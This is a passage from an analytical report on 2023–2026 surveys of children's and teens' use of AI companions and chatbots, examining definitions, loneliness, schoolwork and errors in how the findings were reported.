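| Have applied a social skill practised with a companion | Users | 39 | 28 |
| Have felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | Users | 34 | 24 |
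| Have discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person | Users | 33 | 24 |
| Have shared personal information | Users | 24 | 17 |
| Spend more time with companions than with friends | Users | 6 | 4 |

The trust and satisfaction figures are hard to interpret because they include the 28% of teens who had never used a companion. Half of all teens had little or no trust in companions' advice, and 67% rated the conversations as less satisfying than those with friends. If every non-user gave a negative answer, 32% of users trusted the advice at least quite a bit, and 43% found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. Users were therefore probably more positive than teens overall.

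Klein (2025) made a different error in the press article *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, writing that about one in three companion users found their time with the technology more satisfying than time with friends. That third combines the 21% of all teens who found the conversations as satisfying as those with friends and the 10% who found them more satisfying. Even if all of the 10% were users, they would make up only about 14% of users.

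Of all users, 19% had felt uncomfortable once or twice, 9% occasionally and 6% frequently. Robb and Mann point out that a teen may not recognise an inappropriate conversation as a problem, so the 34% total may miss some harmful exchanges. It may also include teens who met nothing dangerous, because the question covered anything uncomfortable that a companion had said or done. The figure for personal information is also broad, because giving a real name was enough to count.

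### What counted as a companion

Before answering, teens read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The definition contrasted companions with ordinary assistants and listed uses such as talking through feelings, role-playing with fictional characters, or chatting about their day, their interests or "anything on your mind". The main examples were Character.AI and Replika, two apps built for conversation with AI characters, but using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count. The definition excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions.

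This definition depends on both which product teens use and how they use it. A teen who asks ChatGPT to explain a chemistry problem should answer "never", while one who tells it about a quarrel with a friend can count as a companion user. Many teens do both in the same app. A chat about a favourite game could be counted either way, and a single chat counted as companion use is enough to put a teen in the 72%.

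Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, told Klein the figure was so high that he wondered whether some teens had confused companions with the language models behind them, such as ChatGPT. Even if the numbers were somewhat inflated, he added, "it's likely still a lot of kids". The report lists the same possible confusion among its limitations, with homework help from ChatGPT as the example.

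Robb was concerned about teens who misread the question. But the 72% would cover a broad group even if everyone had read it correctly, because the definition includes general chatbots. NORC did not ask which products the teens used, so nobody can separate regular users of Character.AI from teens who had once confided in ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2026) found in autumn 2025 that a majority of teens used AI chatbots, but how many treat them as companions remains uncertain.

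The answers about specific uses suggest a much smaller number. At most 46% of companion users reported any of the social purposes, and that figure assumes that every teen who chose one was a user. In 2025, 9% of teens used a companion as a friend and 12% used one for emotional support. In the spring 2024 survey, about 11% of teens had used AI for company and 13% for advice on a personal issue. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but in both years only about one teen in ten reported each of these more intimate uses.

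Some later accounts left out how broad the definition was. Futurism contrasted companions with general-use chatbots like ChatGPT, although the survey had explicitly allowed for ChatGPT. Common Sense Media's own later slides, also titled *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, repeat the definition almost in full but drop the sentence about ChatGPT and Claude. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) did mention those chatbots, but reported that 72% of teens "use AI for companionship". That figure counted teens who had tried a companion at least once, and many of them did not report companionship as a motive.

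### From survey to proposed ban

In the survey, 80% of users spent more time with friends than with companions, most of them much more. Steyer nevertheless described "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines" in the press release. A single survey can't show that kind of change, and the finding about friends suggests otherwise. Robb was more cautious. He told Klein that he was not "ringing the doomsday bell yet", but he found it worrying that a third of users had taken something serious to a companion instead of a person, and he did not want that share to grow.

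Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) called the use of companions "mainstream teen behavior" and announced support for legislation to ban them for minors. Robb and Mann combined the survey with the group's earlier product tests to argue that nobody under 18 should use "these platforms". They reasoned that because nearly three-quarters of teens had used them, even a low rate of harm would affect many young people. But the tests covered companion apps such as Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, while the 72% of teens counted as users also includes those who had used only a general chatbot. The survey therefore can't show how many teens had used the products that Common Sense Media tested and found unsafe.

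## The 2026 surveys and what can be compared over time

Common Sense Media's census of AI use, published in June 2026, had separate questions about five kinds of AI, whereas the companion survey did not show which kinds teens were using. The census also included tweens (children aged 9 to 12). SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March, reaching them through parents on its probability panel. The margin of error was ±3.8 points and the response rate was 4%.

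Of all the children, 86% used AI in some form, including 24% who used it daily and 28% who used it weekly. The table shows the percentage of each age group that had used each kind of AI.

| Kind of AI | 9–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in search results | 67 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| Chatbots | 58 | 71 | 77 | 67 |
| Image or video generators | 36 | 45 | 46 | 41 |
| Learning tools, such as Khanmigo | 31 | 41 | 47 | 38 |
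| Writing assistants, such as Grammarly | 18 | 37 | 55 | 34 |
| Any AI | 81 | 89 | 92 | 86 |

A note under the report's chart gives AI users as the base for these figures, but that must be a mistake. The 67% is a share of all children, since 823 of the 1,204 had used chatbots, or 68% before weighting. Another 19% of children counted as AI users but had never used a chatbot. Many of them had probably just read the summary above Google's search results, which counted because the question asked how often children "use or interact with" AI.

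Among the 1,032 AI users, 89% used it for fun, 85% for schoolwork, 57% for information about their health or body, and 37% to discuss feelings or personal problems. The 37% includes children who did this less than once a month, and 13% did it at least weekly. When SSRS asked all the children whom they would turn to first with such problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For schoolwork, 23% would turn to a chatbot first.

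Of the children who had used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of these children told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

### Dependency and loneliness

Of the AI users, 20% said going without AI for a month would be hard, including 4% who said "very hard". Among daily users, the total was 42%. Zimmermann, in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, singled out these answers as the census's most striking result. Common Sense Media also counted two other answers as signs of dependency: having trouble with homework when AI was unavailable, and sometimes feeling that AI understood them better than most people. At least one of the three answers was given by 29% of users, but 17% gave only one. The three questions provide a rough count and aren't an established test of dependency. A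 child might also find it somewhat hard to give up a search engine for a month, and SSRS didn't ask about any other technology for comparison.

Children who used AI more often were lonelier. Of the daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used AI less often or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower than children who never used AI (7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5).

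This pattern could arise because time with AI replaces time with friends and makes children lonelier, or because lonely children turn to AI for company. Something else, such as age, could also affect both. Older teens use AI more, and if they are also lonelier than tweens, a link would appear even if AI had no effect on loneliness. The published percentages do not adjust for age. Common Sense Media warns that a single survey cannot settle the question. Repeating the census won't either, because the group plans to question new children each time. Researchers would need to follow the same children to see whether loneliness or heavy AI use came first, and even then, other causes could explain the link.

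The main figure is that 54% of children who used AI daily were lonely. In *New data*, Nesi mistakenly reversed this, writing that 54% of lonely children used AI daily. About 29% of lonely children did, compared with about 20% of other children, as calculated from the loneliness rate and size of each group of users.

### Schoolwork and critical thinking

The August survey covered only schoolwork. In April and May 2026, NORC questioned 1,017 teens aged 13 to 17, a third of them from an opt-in panel, and found that 70% used AI for schoolwork. The margin of error was ±4.3 points.

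Of these users, 63% used answers from AI in at least one of three ways: 25% used an answer as it was, 31% rewrote it to sound like them, and 35% corrected or improved it using what they knew. More (77%) used AI for help other than direct answers, such as brainstorming (45%), checking an answer they had already worked out (43%) or getting feedback on their own writing (40%).

Since 63% and 77% add up to 140%, at least 40% of the users did both. At most 23% of users, or about 16% of all teens, used AI only to get answers. NORC asked how teens used AI but not how often they used it in each way, so a teen who occasionally copies an answer counts the same as one who does it every night.

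Common Sense Media's press release, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), includes the 63% figure but not the 77%. It also omits that when they got stuck on a problem, 65% of all teens first tried to solve it themselves or asked another person, while 10% went first to an AI tool. In the full report, which is more balanced, Common Sense Media writes that the data "does not support a simple story" of teens usually wanting AI to do their work.

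NORC did not test critical thinking. Some uses of AI, such as correcting its answers, may involve hard thinking, while asking it for ideas may let a teen skip the hardest part of an essay. Of the users, 38% said they came up with fewer of their own ideas because AI was available, and 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments. Yet 66% said it helped them understand their work. Many teens have doubts, but experiments provide better evidence of harm. Common Sense Media cites one by Bastani and colleagues, in which general-purpose AI could harm high school students' learning, while a version designed for tutoring largely avoided that harm.

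The report's comparison of attitudes to critical thinking seems to contain an error. The report states that AI users were more likely than non-users to choose fact-checking and critical thinking as one of the three most important skills for their future (31% and 19%). But 50% of all teens chose it, which is impossible if only 31% of users and 19% of non-users did. The two figures add up to 50%, so they are probably shares of the whole sample. In that case, about 44% of users and 63% of non-users chose it, which is the opposite of the report's conclusion.

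The press release also suggests that bans don't work, because 44% of the users had an AI tool blocked at school and 59% of those switched to a personal device. But NORC asked only teens who used AI for schoolwork these questions. That left out any teen a ban had kept from using it altogether, so the figures can't show how well bans work.

### Attitudes in March and free time in October

Echelon Insights and Lake Research Partners conducted the survey of parents and children aged 12 to 17 that Common Sense Media published in March 2026. More than two-thirds of the children used AI regularly, compared with under half of the parents. Most children thought using AI in school assignments was innovative and should be encouraged, while most parents thought it was unacceptable and should have consequences. About three in four of each group supported government oversight of AI. In the press release,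 Steyer said that children used AI more than their parents realised, but the reported usage gap compares children's use with parents' own use and doesn't measure what parents know about their children's use. The press release gives no sample size or margin of error.

In the October survey of media use, 65% of the 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot or companion in their free time, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The share was 36% among 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Of those who had used AI, 11% of teens and 15% of tweens enjoyed it "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment for any screen medium in the survey. In the June census, 89% of AI users had used it for fun. Both results can be true, because a child can try something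 for fun without enjoying it much. The Institute suggests that many children may treat AI as a tool or have mixed feelings about it.

### What students heard from school

The June and August reports differ widely on how many students get guidance about AI at school. In the June report, 73% of children said their school or a teacher had told them what they should and shouldn't use AI for in schoolwork. In the August report, only 44% of teens said a teacher had discussed this. The surveys were about six weeks apart, in the same school year.

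Age does not explain the difference, although the June figures include tweens, who had heard less from school than teens. The middle column below shows estimated June results for ages 13 to 17, with the two teen groups weighted by the number of years of age each covers.

| Topic | June, ages 9–17 (%) | June, ages 13–17 (%, approximate) | August, ages 13–17 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What, or when, to use AI for schoolwork | 73 | 83 | 44 |
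| How to use AI safely | 56 | 62 | 30 |
| How to tell whether AI's information is accurate | 51 | 58 | 26 |

Among teens, the gap on rules grows from 29 points to about 39. The longer time period should also have raised the August figures, because NORC asked whether a teacher had "ever" discussed each topic, while SSRS asked only about the current school year.

Other differences in wording have the opposite effect. SSRS asked whether "your school or a teacher" had "communicated" about each topic, which could include an email, a handbook or a notice on a school laptop. NORC counted only what a teacher had discussed in class. A teen whose school had emailed its AI rules to students could truthfully answer yes in the SSRS survey and leave the box unchecked in NORC's.

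The answer format probably matters too. SSRS had children answer yes or no for each topic, while NORC let teens tick all the topics that applied. Pew Research Center (2019) notes that studies have repeatedly found that more people select each item when they must answer yes or no than when they tick items on a list. People can skim a list and stop after a few ticks, and an empty box can mean "no", "I don't remember" or "I didn't read that far".

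MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* lists six comparisons, in which the average size of this effect ranges from almost nothing to 24 points. The 24-point study combined online and face-to-face answers, which may have inflated the difference. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* describes Pew's own experiment, in which 4,581 adults answered questions about bad experiences in their families and the difference was about 7 points. Even a 24-point effect would leave about 15 points of the gap on rules unexplained, so the broader wording in June probably accounts for much of it.

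Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* concludes that yes-or-no questions are more accurate than select-all-that-apply questions. That favours the June figures as a measure of whether students had heard anything from school, but they can't show how many had discussed AI in class. The August press release states that 73% of teens said teachers had not talked with them about what AI is and how it works, but these teens had only left that box unticked, so 73% is better treated as an upper estimate.

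### Changes since 2023

The surveys' headline figures for AI use rise from 51% in 2023 to 70% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but each covers a different group and a different range of tools.

| Fieldwork | Ages | What counted | Ever used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 14–22 | Generative AI tools, in a single question | 51 |
| Spring 2024 | 13–18 | At least one of four kinds, including AI search | 70 |
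| March 2026 | 9–17 | Any AI, including search summaries, learning tools and writing assistants | 86 |

The growing list of tools would raise the figures even if nobody changed their habits. The younger sample in 2026 would lower them, since tweens use AI less than teens. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the 70% and 86% are not strictly comparable.

Comparing teens' use of the same kind of tool measures growth better, and the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on policy, provides an outside check. Pew surveyed 1,458 parent-teen pairs in September and October 2025. Ipsos ran the survey on its probability panel, which had also supplied most of the 2024 sample. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reported the first results, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) added those on schoolwork and parents. The table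 shows percentages of all teens or all parents. The figures from the June census are estimates for ages 13 to 17.

| Measure | Spring 2024 | Autumn 2025 (Pew) | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teens using chatbots | 51 | 64 | 73 (June census) |
| Teens using AI for schoolwork | 40 | 54 (chatbots only) | 70 (August survey), 83 (June census) |
| Teens using AI for personal advice or to discuss feelings | 13 | 12 | 38 (June census) |
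| Parents who think their teen uses AI | 28 | 51 (chatbots only) | not published |

The evidence that chatbot use rose is good. Pew's figure was 13 points above the 2024 figure for having ever used a chatbot, even though Pew asked whether teens "ever use" chatbots, which could leave out some who had tried one and stopped. Daily use grew faster, from 11% of teens in 2024 to about three in ten in Pew's survey. The share who had ever used a chatbot was higher again in the June census, but this further rise is less certain because a different firm asked a different question.

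Schoolwork use also rose substantially between 2024 and 2026, but the 2026 level depends heavily on which tools count as AI. The jump from 40% to 70% may overstate the increase because the August survey used a broader definition of an AI tool, and 41% of the teens it counted as users named reading or writing assistants such as Grammarly. Only 68% of those users, or about 48% of all teens, used general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini for schoolwork. That is slightly below Pew's 54%, perhaps because teens ticked these tools from a list. Pew's figure covers chatbots only, while the 40% from 2024 covered every kind of generative AI, so the 14-point rise between them is probably an underestimate. The June census gives about 83%, but its definition of AI included search summaries.

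The apparent tripling of personal use is much less believable. The 2024 survey asked about advice on a personal issue and Pew asked about emotional support or advice, while SSRS asked about "discussing your feelings or personal problems", which could include a single complaint about homework. SSRS also asked how often children did this, and offered eight answers that meant some use and only one that meant none. About 11% of all the children did it at least weekly. In Pew's survey, 16% of teens had used chatbots for casual conversation. Pew's survey also casts doubt on the spring 2025 finding that 72% of teens had used AI companions, since only 64% told Pew that autumn that they used chatbots at all.

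Parents seem to know more than they did in 2024, when only 28% thought their teen used generative AI. In Pew's survey, 51% thought their teen used chatbots, 18% thought not, 28% were unsure and 4% had never heard of chatbots. Part of this change comes from the wording of Pew's question to parents, which named ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai, while the earlier survey named no products. The 13-point gap between the shares of parents and teens who reported teen chatbot use in Pew's survey also understates how many parents didn't know. Even if every parent who said yes was right, a fifth of the teens who used chatbots had a parent who didn't know. Conversations at home increased more modestly, from 45% of parents who had talked with their child about generative AI in 2024 to 54% who talked with their teen about chatbots in Pew's survey.

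More schools seem to have rules on generative AI, or at least more students know about them. In 2024, 27% of teens said their school had no rules and 35% said it had some. In the August 2026 survey, 9% said their school didn't seem to have any, 33% said they could use AI and understood the rules, and 23% said their school banned it. The newer question offered more ways to express uncertainty, which may have drawn some teens away from "no rules", but that hardly explains why so many more could describe their school's policy.

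Differences between groups within the same survey are easier to compare across years, because everyone in a survey answered the same questions. In 2023 and 2024, Black and Latino young people used AI more often than white young people. McClain and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, when about six in ten Black and Hispanic teens had used chatbots for schoolwork, compared with about half of white teens. In the June 2026 census, 53% of Black and 55% of Latino AI users used it for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 44% of white users.
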